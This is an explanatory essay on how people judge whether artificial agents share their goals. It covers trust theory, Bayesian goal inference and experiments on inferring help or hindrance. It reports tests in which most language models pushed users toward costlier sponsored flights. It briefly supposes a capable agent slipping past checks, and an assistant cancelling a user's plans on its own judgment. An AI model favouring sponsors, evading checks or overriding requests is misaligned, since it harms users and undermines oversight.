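# Shared Goals and Trust in Artificial Agents: How People Judge Whether a Machine Wants What They Want

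## What it means to trust an agent and to share its goals

An artificial agent is a program or machine that selects actions to pursue an objective, such as a chatbot that books travel, a warehouse robot, or a program that plays a bargaining game. People who leave a task to such an agent have to judge what it can do, and often also what its goals are. It is not obvious how much their trust depends on what they think its goals are.

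Suppose a traveller asks a travel site's assistant for help getting to Mumbai. The site lists two flights with similar schedules, one for about $600 and one for about $1,300, and the airline selling the more expensive one pays the site a commission. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave choices like this to 23 of the large language models behind chatbots. The site's instructions encouraged each model to favour the sponsoring airlines but did not order it to. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on twelve models and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 45 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 71 percent implied by the original results. They suspect that the model offered under that name had changed between the two studies.

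These are tests, and advertising in real assistants looks more restrained so far. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the platforms' documents describe clearly labelled sponsored units, and no publicly documented system auctions ad space inside the generated answer.

Still, the traveller in the example sees only that the assistant recommended the $1,300 flight, not why. It may have overlooked the cheaper fare, or it may have found both and ranked them by what the site earns. Oversights should become rarer as models improve, but a more capable assistant could also be better at steering her towards flights that earn a commission. Does the traveller need to believe that the assistant wants what she wants, or is it enough that it keeps finding good flights?

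### Trust and reliance

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to an agent's actions because one expects them to turn out well for oneself. This wording closely follows the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about managers and employees. Most later researchers start from that definition, in which the truster expects the other party to do a particular thing that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party.

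Vulnerability is central to trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. Mayer and colleagues do not count this as trust, because the employee has little to lose. Predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that makes employees reluctant to tell him about problems.

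Reliance means acting on an agent's output or leaving a task to it, whatever one believes about its aims. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Operators may trust an automated system but not rely on it because they have no time to switch it on. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgments about as much on advice from either. So a traveller who clicks "book" has relied on the assistant, but the click alone is weak evidence that she trusts it.

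Some philosophers think the word "trust" doesn't apply to machines. They argue that trust requires a partner who can have goodwill or answer to a commitment, and that because an AI system can do neither, people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is right, people may still treat AI systems as things to be trusted, and some evidence suggests they do. In another preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

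### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within some domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other party wants to do them good, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Someone who faithfully follows the principle of making money at any cost lacks integrity in this sense, unless the truster accepts that principle.

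Mayer and colleagues illustrate the division with a junior employee and a possible mentor who knows the profession and has a spotless reputation. The employee might still not confess a serious mistake to this person, because a mentor with no particular attachment to the employee might use the confession for the good of the company. A devoted mentor who does not know how the company works could do just as much damage. A shortage of any one quality can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues leave open how much the other qualities can make up for it.

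Lee and See adapted the scheme of ability, integrity and benevolence to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, process controllers and similar systems. Performance replaces ability and covers what the automation does and how reliably. Process replaces integrity and covers how the algorithms work and whether they suit the situation. Purpose replaces benevolence and covers why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as intended. Lee and See concede that purpose is an awkward fit, because loyalty and goodwill presuppose intentions, which automation lacks. They therefore attribute the intentions to the designers and treat the machine as embodying them.

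The accidents that open their review are failures of performance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. The system was faulty, but no sponsor had influenced its course. Operators of such machines could take the purpose for granted and ask only whether the machine worked. Users of the travel assistant can't take its purpose for granted. This may be why recent questionnaires, as Everett and colleagues note, ask about a system's sincerity and ethics as well as its reliability. Social psychologists have an older term, "warmth", for the judgment that someone has good intentions toward us.

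### Utility, belief and choice

Much of the research on how people judge an agent's aims uses a utility function, U(o), which ranks outcomes o numerically by how much the agent wants them. For a programmed agent, this is usually called the reward function. Utility differs from money. Paying an extra $700 is crippling for someone with $400 and a nuisance for someone with $200,000. Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth over that range, and the commission from 1 to 20 percent, to compute what each recommendation was worth to the user and to the company.

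Actions seldom guarantee an outcome, so an agent weighs each outcome's utility by its probability. The result is the expected utility of an action a:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose a flight with a short connection has a utility of 10 if the traveller makes the connection and 0 if she misses it. If she has an 80 percent chance of making it, the flight's expected utility is 8, which is better than a direct flight with a guaranteed utility of 7. If her chance is only 60 percent, the expected utility falls to 6 and the direct flight is better.

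Real agents do not always take the better option. The softmax rule describes a chooser who takes better options more often:

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

The sum runs over all the available actions a′, and β measures how consistently the agent follows its ranking. Suppose the cheaper of two flights is better by 2.2 units. At β = 1, the agent picks it about 90 percent of the time. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to pick either flight, and as β grows, it picks the better one almost every time. The logistic regression that Wu and colleagues fitted to the models' recommendations is similar to this two-option case, but includes a constant for any general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. Maier and colleagues interpret the constant for GPT-3.5, about 0.85, as a base probability of 70 percent.

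An observer works in the other direction, from the choice back to the goal behind it. The observer's prior belief, P(g), is the probability that she gives to a goal g before seeing the agent act, and the posterior belief, P(g | a), is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / P(a)

Suppose the traveller initially thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the assistant ranks flights by what is good for her and a 20 percent chance that it ranks them by commission. An assistant that serves her recommends the expensive flight 10 percent of the time, as in the softmax example, while one that follows the commission recommends it 70 percent of the time. After one recommendation of the expensive flight, her confidence that the assistant serves her drops to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14), or about 36 percent. A recommendation of the cheap flight would have raised it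 to about 92 percent. But if the sponsoring airline also sells the cheapest seat, both kinds of assistant will recommend it about equally often, and the traveller will learn almost nothing about which kind she has.

### Four ways of sharing a goal

"It shares my goals" can mean four different things, and one trip to Mumbai is enough to pull them apart.

The agent may want the same outcomes as I do, so that its utility function ranks them as mine does. A conference organiser wants a traveller to be in Mumbai by Monday as much as the traveller does, but may not care what the traveller's ticket costs, in which case they share only the goal of getting her there on time.

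The agent may give weight to my welfare. We can write this as U(agent) = U(own) + w × U(mine), where w is the welfare weight, or how much the agent values my gain relative to its own. Psychologists also call it the welfare tradeoff ratio. At w = 1 my gain counts as much as the agent's, at zero the agent is indifferent to me, and below zero it would give up some of its own welfare to see me worse off. The traveller's brother has a high w, but he hopes she misses the plane because he thinks the journey will ruin her health.

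An agent's incentives may happen to match its user's. For example, a travel site may earn a commission from a sponsoring airline that is the cheapest this week. The site then earns its commission by selling a traveler the ticket she would have chosen anyway. This arrangement doesn't depend on her welfare, and it lasts only until the fares change.

Finally, the agent may act on my behalf, using my ranking of outcomes to decide what to do. A travel clerk on a flat fee can dislike a traveller, think her itinerary foolish and still book it exactly as asked. If she asks for something that is bad for her, the clerk books it, whereas the brother tries to talk her out of it.

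Writers on trust easily switch between these relations. Mayer and colleagues' definition of benevolence is close to a welfare weight, since it excludes the profit motive. Lee and See, summarising them, describe benevolence as the alignment of the trustee's motives with the truster's, which could equally well mean agreement on outcomes. Lee and See's own counterpart to benevolence, purpose, comes closest to acting on someone's behalf, provided that the designers meant the machine to serve its user.

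Mayer and colleagues say in their 1995 scheme that matching incentives can allow cooperation without trust. When the other party's motives will clearly lead it to do what one wants, one has little or no vulnerability. That seems right for the week when the fares match and the traveller knows it, but she is vulnerable if she cannot see when the match ends.

### Whose goals?

Up to four sets of aims may be in question with an AI system, compared with at least one person's motives with a human clerk.

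The developer builds the model and has commercial aims. In *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) treat all AI agents as designed systems that do not choose their own higher-order goals. They expect these agents to carry goals, such as profit, that serve their designers rather than the people working with them. The operator is the business that puts the model into a product, here the travel site. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see, and the sponsor's interest reaches the model through that prompt. The user also has aims, but states only some of them in the request.

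Training can also give a model goals. It adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, and the resulting tendencies may not be the ones the developer intended. In the flight test, under the same soft instruction, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 28 percent. The operator's wishes were identical, so the difference must come from the models, though the rates alone are not enough to tell whether either developer intended it. This raises some doubt about Lee and See's idea that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, which fits an autopilot better than a system whose behaviour nobody wrote out line by line.

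Saying that a model "wants" something need not be a claim about its inner life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it and working out what it would be sensible for it to do given those. Someone playing chess against a computer, for example, can expect it to protect its queen without knowing its code. Predicting a system this way does not settle whether it has a mind. Dennett thought there was little more to having beliefs than being reliably predictable in this way, but many philosophers think more is required. A utility function fitted to a model's recommendations does not settle the question either, because it summarises the model's choices whether or not beliefs and goals produced them.

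### Do people require shared goals, should they, and do they judge them correctly?

Psychological research, rather than definitions, has to establish whether people actually require shared goals before they trust a machine. Tsumura and Yamada (2025), in *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust*, distinguish reliability trust, which they say assumes mutual interest, from decision trust, which does not require aligned goals. Yet the definition they quote describes reliability trust only as the subjective probability that another party will do something on which one's welfare depends. That probability can be high without mutual interest, for example when the other party would be penalized for not acting.

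Whether people *should* require an agent to share their goals depends on how much they could lose and on what besides the agent's goals constrains its behaviour. People might demand shared goals when a contract would protect them just as well, or fail to ask about an agent's goals when those goals matter a great deal.

Whether people judge an agent's goals *correctly* is a separate question, and answering it requires some fact to check the judgment against. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, either of which can occur without the other. In a laboratory game, the experimenter writes the agent's reward function and can check participants' guesses against it. Researchers studying a commercial assistant have no such reference, so they have to infer its leanings from what it does, much as the traveller must. But they can run the same request hundreds of times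 and change the commission between runs.

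## When trust requires shared goals and when it does not

Philosophers disagree about whether trusting someone involves believing that they share one's goals. Some include that belief, or something close to it, in their definition of trust. Others think it is enough to expect good behaviour, whatever the reason for it.

### Good will, self-interest and alignment

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from relying on them. In her account, we trust people when we depend on their good will toward us. If we depend on something else, such as their habits or their fear of punishment, we are only relying on them. For example, Kant's neighbours used his routine as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down. Customers rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves.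 They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as keeping them safe doesn't reduce his profits.

Baier's analysis suggests that good will matters when the trusted person has discretion, even if the profit motive is enough to keep food safe. She describes trusting as letting someone take care of a thing one values and leaving them some choice about how to do it. Even a child sent to post a letter may find the mailbox sealed and have to decide what to do next. The truster cannot spell out such choices in advance, and a surgeon or plumber who acts against a client's interests can pass the result off as an honest mistake. The client cannot inspect every choice, so she has to count on the motives behind them. The traveller with the $1,300 recommendation is in much the same position.

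Baier's good will is roughly a positive welfare weight. But she thinks the best reason for confidence is that the thing at stake is a common good, so that the trusted person would harm himself by harming it. A child's health is a common good of this kind for the child and a loving parent. A parent who cares about the child's health and success mainly out of pride may be just as dependable about them, and Baier allows that the child can have good reason for confidence in this parent too. That confidence depends on the parent and child wanting the same outcome, and doesn't require the parent to feel much love.

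In *Internet Capital*, the political scientist Russell Hardin (2004) grounds trust in self-interest within an ongoing relationship in which two people do things for each other. If a customer is quite sure that her travel agent values their relationship enough to want to continue it, she can trust him, because he has his own reasons to take her interests into account. Hardin calls this "encapsulated interest". It is a firmer basis for trust than incentives that happen to match. An agent who lives off repeat business has a reason to care what the customer pays next week, but the operator of a site whose sponsor happens to be the cheapest airline this week may not.

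Hardin himself points out that encapsulated interest also has limits. Nobody can maintain such relationships with vast numbers of people, and even a good relationship isn't enough when the stakes are very large. He asks to whom one would sell a house if the buyer's promise to make monthly payments for twenty years were legally unenforceable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives a further objection, in which an employer treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He serves most of their interests in order to maintain the relationship, so he seems to count as trustworthy in Hardin's sense, though the women would disagree if they knew his reason. Hardin could reply that his claim covers only the truster's interests "in the relevant matter", a limit he states in a passage from his 2002 book quoted in the terminology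 database of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. The women could then trust the employer only about pay and hours. But with this reply Hardin would concede that a wish to keep the relationship going protects only the interests whose neglect would end it. Similarly, a company that lives off subscriptions has a reason to keep its users satisfied, but less reason to serve them well where they would never notice the difference.

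Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, apply these ideas to AI. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, which develops such assistants. They ask when a user's trust is justified, meaning that her evidence gives her good reason to think the assistant trustworthy. In their view, the assistant must be competent, meaning able to do what it is supposed to do, and aligned with the user's values and interests. Its developer must also have the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to make it serve users.

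Competence is not enough to make an assistant trustworthy. Manzini and colleagues point out that assistants carry out long sequences of actions that the user has not specified one by one. Developers have their own goals, such as profit, that may compete with the user's, and they know much more than users about what the system optimises for. The researchers describe a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend booking holidays to her taste, when it is designed to favour hotels and airlines that have paid for access to her. This assistant may have no defect, and a test of its skill at booking holidays might not reveal the problem.

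This is close to Baier's argument from discretion, and it seems right for an agent with that much freedom. But Manzini and colleagues use "alignment" broadly, for both benevolence and integrity in Mayer and colleagues' scheme, and they mention both values and interests. The traveller's worried brother and the obliging clerk could both count as aligned with her in this sense.

### Trust without matching aims

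People leave tasks to things that have no goals, such as alarm clocks. Baier's account allows for this, because she would call it reliance rather than trust. Strangers are a harder case for her account, because people ordinarily say they trust strangers without knowing how those strangers feel about them.

Several philosophers therefore no longer require trustworthy people to have a particular motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Urban Walker thinks that people are trustworthy if they act as they should, even if they do so out of pride in their role or fear of penalties. For Katherine Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it. The commitment need not be what motivates them, and they need not have made it to the person who trusts them. For example, a parent can trust her daughter's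 friend to keep a promise to take the daughter home from a party.

Commitments don't explain every case of trust either. Andrew Kirton gives the example of an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. The rescuers had a duty to save officers first, but the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, and the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore that duty. When they followed it, he felt betrayed, because he had counted on them to care as he did about getting the drowning men out first.

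In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta proposed a much less demanding definition of trustworthiness, which *The practice of trust* quotes. Calling someone trustworthy means that they are likely enough to do something beneficial, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with them. The definition doesn't require any particular motive. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, in *Prior to Trust* (2024), also leave aims out of their two definitions of trust in an AI system. In the first, a person has evidence that the system behaves as she expects. In the second, its output must also fit what she already believes. Their example is an image classifier that labels a Siberian husky a wolf. A dog trainer may accept that the classifier is reliable overall and still reject that label. These definitions seem adequate for a classifier, since it has little discretion and a person who knows dogs can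 check its answers. The traveller would find checking harder, because a recommendation that serves the sponsor can look sensible.

Contracts and institutions can also stand in for shared goals. Hardin would not call it trust if the other party were acting at gunpoint, because the risk of default would be so small. He lists third-party certification among the less extreme ways to secure good behaviour from people we would not otherwise trust. *Cooperation Without Trust?*, which he wrote with Karen Cook and Margaret Levi, argues more broadly that institutions are generally a more dependable way to secure cooperation than faith in other people. Manzini and colleagues describe a similar attitude, which some philosophers call "confidence". For example, a patient may know nothing about a doctor's motives and still expect good care because of licensing, professional norms and the law. For AI assistants,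 they want evidence from the system's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight, and they expect this evidence to reduce the need for trust.

Much of this dispute is about what "trust" means. Baier reserves the word for expectations that rest on good will, while Gambetta applies it to any sufficiently confident expectation. If trust means being willing to be vulnerable because one expects things to turn out well, that expectation may rest on shared goals, a contract or both. Whichever definition one prefers, there is still the practical question of how sure a person must be that an agent's aims match hers before it makes sense to leave it a task.

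### An illustrative decision rule

A simple calculation gives a partial answer. The numbers are invented. Let p be the probability that the agent's aims match the user's. If they match, relying on the agent brings her a gain G. If they don't, it brings a loss L. Doing without the agent brings nothing either way. The expected value of relying is then

EV(rely) = p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is positive when

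p > L / (G + L)

Suppose an assistant saves the traveller $10 worth of time if it serves her and costs her $10 if it serves someone else. She should use it if p, the probability that it serves her, is above 10/20, or 0.5. If she gives it free use of a bank account, an assistant that serves someone else could cost her $990. The gain is still $10, and the threshold rises to 990/1,000, or 0.99. If the bank's checks stop 90 percent of the harm, the loss falls to $99 and the threshold to 99/109, or about 0.91.

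In the earlier example, after the assistant recommended the cheap flight, the traveller's confidence that it served her rose to about 92 percent. That level is enough for the $10 risk, far too low for the open bank account, and barely enough for the account once the checks are in place. After the assistant recommended the expensive flight, her confidence was about 36 percent, too low for any of the three.

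Tsumura and Yamada take two definitions from Jøsang and colleagues that fit this calculation. Reliability trust is only a probability, while decision trust is the willingness to rely on the other party despite possible bad outcomes. Two travellers can have the same reliability trust in an assistant but differ in decision trust because one has more to lose. If aims are the only thing in doubt, as the rule assumes, p is the reliability trust, and comparing it with the threshold gives the decision.

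The rule also covers cases where shared goals hardly matter. A courier who would rather keep a parcel delivers it anyway if he would lose his job for stealing it. The customer gains from relying on him whatever his aims, so the value of p doesn't matter. Similarly, a traveller doesn't need to know the site's goals if the sponsor's flight is certain to be the cheapest.

More freedom of action usually lets an agent do more damage, which raises L, and also gives it more options that it and the user can rank differently. The conference organiser who wants the traveller in Mumbai by Monday, and doesn't care what she pays, is a good agent for choosing among flights at the same fare. If he can choose among all fares, the difference in their goals begins to cost her money.

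The need for shared goals rises with the stakes and with how freely the agent can act. People's reactions seem to follow this pattern to some extent, since in experiments with artificial agents, mismatched values lowered trust mainly when the risk was high.

### Where the rule is too simple

The rule allows for only two kinds of agent, but real agents can depart from a user's aims in small or large ways. Suppose the assistant has an 80 percent chance of serving the traveller, for a gain of $10, a 19 percent chance of favouring sponsors, at a cost of $10, and a 1 percent chance of emptying the account, at a cost of $990. The expected value of relying on it is $8 − $1.90 − $9.90, a loss of $3.80. A traveller who thought only about sponsors would still rely on it, because the 80 percent chance of matching aims exceeds the 50 percent threshold.

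Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, offer a more general version. They treat trust as an increasing function of the probability that an agent will fulfil a "contract", by which they mean a standard of performance that the person expects. The person has several candidate models M of the agent in mind, each with its own abilities and goals, and adds up over all of them:

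P(contract met) = Σ P(contract met | M) × P(M)

Doubts about either the agent's goals or its abilities can lower this total. When Zahedi and colleagues changed what participants believed about an agent, the participants' questionnaire ratings of trust also changed.

Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when the probability a person assigns to the agent fulfilling the contract equals the real probability. When the stakes are high, a small error in that estimate can cause a large loss. A traveller who estimates the probability at 0.995 expects to gain $5 on average by handing over the unprotected bank account. If the real probability is 0.90, she loses $90 on average.

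The 90 percent figure for the checks is also doubtful, because it assumes they stop every agent equally well, and a capable agent may know what they look for. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a more capable agent would not necessarily have better aims. If a capable agent with the wrong aims got past the checks half the time, the expected loss would be $495 and the threshold 0.98. Human review has a related weakness. Manzini and colleagues warn that people who rely on an assistant for things like managing their finances may lack the expertise to challenge its recommendations.

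Checking also takes time. If reviewing the assistant's payments takes $2 worth of the traveller's time, the threshold with checks rises from about 91 percent to 93 percent, so her 92 percent is no longer enough. If she reviewed every step, the assistant might not save her any time.

People can also lose something by doing without the agent, though the rule counts that loss as zero. Baier notes that people may have no choice but to keep buying from the local shop even after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. If going without the assistant would cost the traveller $10, the threshold in the first example drops from 0.5 to zero, and she should use even an assistant that she strongly suspects of working for someone else. Manzini and colleagues worry about a similar case, where assistants control access to healthcare or government benefits and people who distrust them lose out.

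### Why shared goals are not enough

The rule also assumes that the agent is competent. If q is the probability that an agent with matching aims does the job properly, and a botched job costs as much as a disloyal one, the condition becomes p × q > L / (G + L). With the open bank account the threshold is 0.99, so an assistant that gets things right 98 percent of the time falls short even if the traveller is certain of its aims. She would lose $10 on average by trusting it. The devoted but clueless mentor in Mayer and colleagues' example is dangerous for the same reason.

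An able agent with the right goals can still have false beliefs. The flight with the short connection was the better choice if the traveller had an 80 percent chance of making the connection, but the worse one if she had a 60 percent chance. An assistant with exactly her utility function but outdated information about the airport might believe the chance is 80 percent when it is 60, and book the wrong flight. To an observer, this error may look just like a bias toward the connecting airline. Manzini and colleagues mention a medical assistant trained on a forum where non-experts discuss their health. Even if its developer wants only good advice for patients, the assistant would likely give advice that sounds convincing but is unsafe.

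People who share a goal can also disagree about how to pursue it. Baier observes that a parent's love rules out ill will but usually doesn't guarantee agreement with the child on how best to look after the goods they both care about. She also imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. He may be full of good will, but he is still untrustworthy as a babysitter because nobody put the walls in his care. In another example, a stranger grabs a reader from behind in a library to teach her to be more careful. Both want the reader to be safe in the long run, but the reader never entrusted her safety to the stranger.

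The babysitter and the stranger give plenty of weight to another person's welfare but fail at acting on that person's behalf. An artificial agent with broad permissions could fail in the same way. A travel assistant might cancel a tiring side trip because it predicts, perhaps correctly, that the traveller will be happier without it. The traveller would need some assurance that the assistant keeps to what she asked for, since greater confidence in its benevolence would not protect her against this.

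### Whether a machine can only be relied on

The objection that people can rely on machines but not trust them, because machines cannot have good will, still allows trust in some non-human entities. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier includes "artificial" persons such as firms and nations among those we can trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Karen Jones took a similar position in 1996, interpreting "having a will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies but holding that people can only rely on machinery. Tsumura and Yamada cite a related argument by Ryan, who concluded that people should not regard even sophisticated AI systems as inherently trustworthy.

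Manzini and colleagues concede that trust may be a category error where it assumes that a machine has inner motives, and that an AI system cannot truly betray anyone. But they give several reasons for keeping the word "trust".

People can trust a machine indirectly, by trusting those who built or tested it. This gives the user someone to hold responsible. It works less well as a guide to what the machine will do, because training can produce tendencies that the developer did not intend. A user who correctly judges a company's motives could therefore still misjudge its model.

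Another reply is that many people know they are dealing with a machine and still experience the relationship as one of trust, which leaves them open to exploitation by whoever controls the machine. That is a good reason for psychologists to study such trust, as Everett and colleagues also argue. But it doesn't show that the trust is fitting, since a critic can accept all of this and still call the feeling an illusion.

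Manzini and colleagues also use the distinction against the critics, arguing that trust may suit AI systems better than reliance does. Many philosophers describe mere reliance as resting on regular, predictable behaviour, which AI systems are often too complex and opaque to provide, whereas trust involves uncertainty. This argument seems too quick, because dice are unpredictable too and people don't trust them. Unlike dice, an assistant selects actions in pursuit of an objective, which may differ from the user's.

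An assistant can have such an objective without having a will or feelings toward the user. The objection therefore matters for whether she would be justified in feeling betrayed and whom she may blame. It matters much less for what she should find out before giving the assistant access to her bank account, because she could lose $990 even if she says she is only relying on it.

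## Bayesian models of inferring help, harm and indifference from actions

To apply the decision rule, the traveller needs a probability that the assistant's aims match hers. She can calculate one with Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example, but only if she knows how often each kind of assistant would recommend the expensive flight. People rarely know such frequencies, but they usually know what an agent did and roughly what someone with a given goal would do in its place. Cognitive scientists have built models of how people infer an agent's goal from its actions, and have tested them mostly on short animations of shapes moving around mazes.

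### Working back from actions to goals

Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals by asking which goals would make its observed actions sensible. The observer starts with a list of possible goals and, for each one, works out how likely a roughly efficient agent would be to take each available action. When she sees what the agent does, she uses Bayes' rule to shift her belief towards the goals that made this action likely.

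An efficient agent looks more than one step ahead, so the models score an action a in a situation s by what it brings now and later:

Q(s, a) = R(s) − C(a) + γ × V(s′)

R(s) is the reward of the present situation for an agent with the goal in question, C(a) is the cost of the action, and V(s′) is the value the agent can expect from the situation that follows. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities. For a series of actions, the observer multiplies the probabilities together:

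P(g | a₁ … aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

The sign ∝ means that she still has to divide by the total over all goals, so that the results add up to 1.

*Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008) tested a Bayesian model of goal inference against the judgments of 20 members of the MIT community. Participants watched a red and a green dot, described as aliens, move around a walled grid, and judged whether each was approaching or avoiding the other. In the model, an approaching dot gains from a shorter path to the other dot, and an avoiding dot gains from a longer one.

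Participants took the walls into account when judging whether one dot was approaching another. A dot trapped in a corner may have to run past its pursuer to escape, so getting closer doesn't always mean approaching on purpose. When Red headed towards Green and ignored an exit behind it, participants were nearly sure that Red was approaching. When the wall had no such exit, they were uncertain. In three of the layouts, the dots followed identical paths and only the gaps in the wall differed, yet participants' judgments changed. The planning model predicted these changes accurately, while a simpler model based on changes in distance predicted none of them.

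An observer has to consider what the agent could have done instead. For example, recommending the $1,300 flight is good evidence of bias if the $600 flight had seats left, but almost no evidence if it was full.

### Helping as a weight on another's reward

An agent can approach another without knowing anything about what the other wants. Helping is more complicated, because it depends on the other's goal. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), defined the reward of a helping or hindering agent as

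R(agent) = ρ × E[R(other)] − C(action)

Here ρ is the agent's welfare weight, which is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. E[R(other)] is the reward the agent expects the other to get, based on its own beliefs about the other's goals and plans. The definition doesn't depend on any particular movement, so an agent can help by pushing, clearing a path or getting out of the way.

The other agent's "reward" is whatever it is trying to reach, and in a maze nothing else is good for it. A helper who cares about the agent's welfare would therefore act the same way as one who is only acting on its behalf, so these experiments can't separate the two motives.

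An invented one-step example shows how the inference works. An agent can move, at a cost of 1, or stay put, at a cost of 0.1. If it moves, another agent gains 2. The observer thinks weights of 1, 0 and −1 are equally likely. The costs and the softmax parameter of 2 come from Ullman and colleagues.

For an agent with a weight of 1, moving is worth 1 × 2 − 1 = 1 and staying is worth −0.1. The probability that it moves is

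exp(2 × 1) / [exp(2 × 1) + exp(2 × −0.1)] ≈ 0.90

For an indifferent agent, moving is worth −1, and the probability that it moves falls to 0.14. For a hinderer, moving is worth −3, and the probability is 0.003. Because the priors are equal, the observer divides each of the three probabilities by their sum, about 1.045. After seeing the agent move, she assigns a probability of 0.86 to helping, 0.14 to indifference and 0.003 to hindering.

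The table gives this result and three variations on it.

| What the observer sees | Helping | Indifferent | Hindering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moves, at a cost of 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| The agent moves, and the move also earns it 2 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| The agent could have moved at a cost of 1 but stays put | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| The agent moves, and moving costs no more than staying | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

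When the move also earns the agent 2, an indifferent agent would make it 90 percent of the time for its own benefit. Help that also serves the helper is therefore weak evidence about its goals. Even after ten such moves in a row, the probability of helping rises only to 0.74, which is lower than after a single move that reduced the agent's own payoff. Ten moves do practically rule out hindering, because a hinderer would have to keep giving up more than it earned. The travel site is in this position in weeks when its sponsor is also the cheapest airline. The traveller can become confident that the site isn't hostile to her, but still not know whether it wants to help her.

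Staying put is also ambiguous. It suggests the agent doesn't want to help, but it fits indifference nearly as well as ill will, because neither an indifferent nor a hostile agent would give something up to benefit the other. An agent that cares somewhat might also stay put. With a weight of 0.25, it values the other's gain of 2 at only 0.5, less than it would lose by moving, so it stays put about 69 percent of the time. The more an agent gives up to help, the larger its weight probably is, and researchers have since measured how people estimate such weights.

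### What people saw in the maze

Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults videos of a small and a large agent in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent was heading for one of these, and about 40 percent of its moves failed. The large agent never failed, and it could push the small one around. In 12 of the 24 scenarios it could also push a boulder. The researchers stopped each video at three points and also showed it in full, which made 96 clips. After each clip, participants judged which of four goals the large agent had: reaching the flower, reaching the tree, helping the small agent or hindering it. They also rated their confidence.

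In one scenario, the large agent pushes the boulder off the small agent's shortest route to the flower. It then pushes the small agent onto the flower and lets it rest there. In another, the large agent passes over both the flower and the tree, so at first either could be its goal. Then it takes a step that blocks the small agent's way, and both the participants' and the model's judgments shift sharply towards hindering.

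Ullman and colleagues compared inverse planning with a model that used ten visual cues, such as how far the large agent had just moved and how close each agent was to the flower. They weighted the cues to fit the participants' judgments. The correlation with those judgments was 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The overall gap is small because the cue model did slightly better than inverse planning on the flower and the tree, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.90 against 0.79 and 0.77. It did much worse on the social goals, with 0.67 against 0.86 for helping and 0.66 against 0.81 for hindering. For telling helping from hindering, its correlation was only 0.44, compared with 0.73 for inverse planning. In many clips where participants were sure that the large agent was helping, the cue model rated helping and hindering about equally likely.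 Both involve staying near the small agent and away from the objects, so cues of distance and movement don't distinguish them well.

The cue model also transferred badly. When its cues were fitted to the scenarios without a boulder, its correlation with judgments of the boulder scenarios was 0.42, and when they were fitted to the boulder scenarios, its correlation with judgments of the others was 0.36. Inverse planning needed no new definition of helping when the boulder appeared, because clearing a path raises the other agent's expected reward just as a push does. But it also had some flexibility, since the researchers averaged over a range of reward sizes and weights that they had chosen because it fitted the clips well.

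By the end of the full videos, the goal people judged most likely matched the planning model's in 23 of the 24 scenarios, though the two sometimes differed earlier on. In one scenario, the small agent is already at the entrance to the room with the flower. The large agent pushes it once in the right direction and then goes to the tree. Participants took the push as strong evidence of helping. In the model it is weak evidence, because the small agent was almost there anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. People may give credit for a helpful gesture even when it makes little difference. If so, an agent could earn a reputation for caring without doing much to help.

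Ullman and colleagues point out another gap in their model. Its helper acts only if the other agent has some chance of getting a worthwhile reward, whereas people often help others pursue a goal even when they think it is out of reach.

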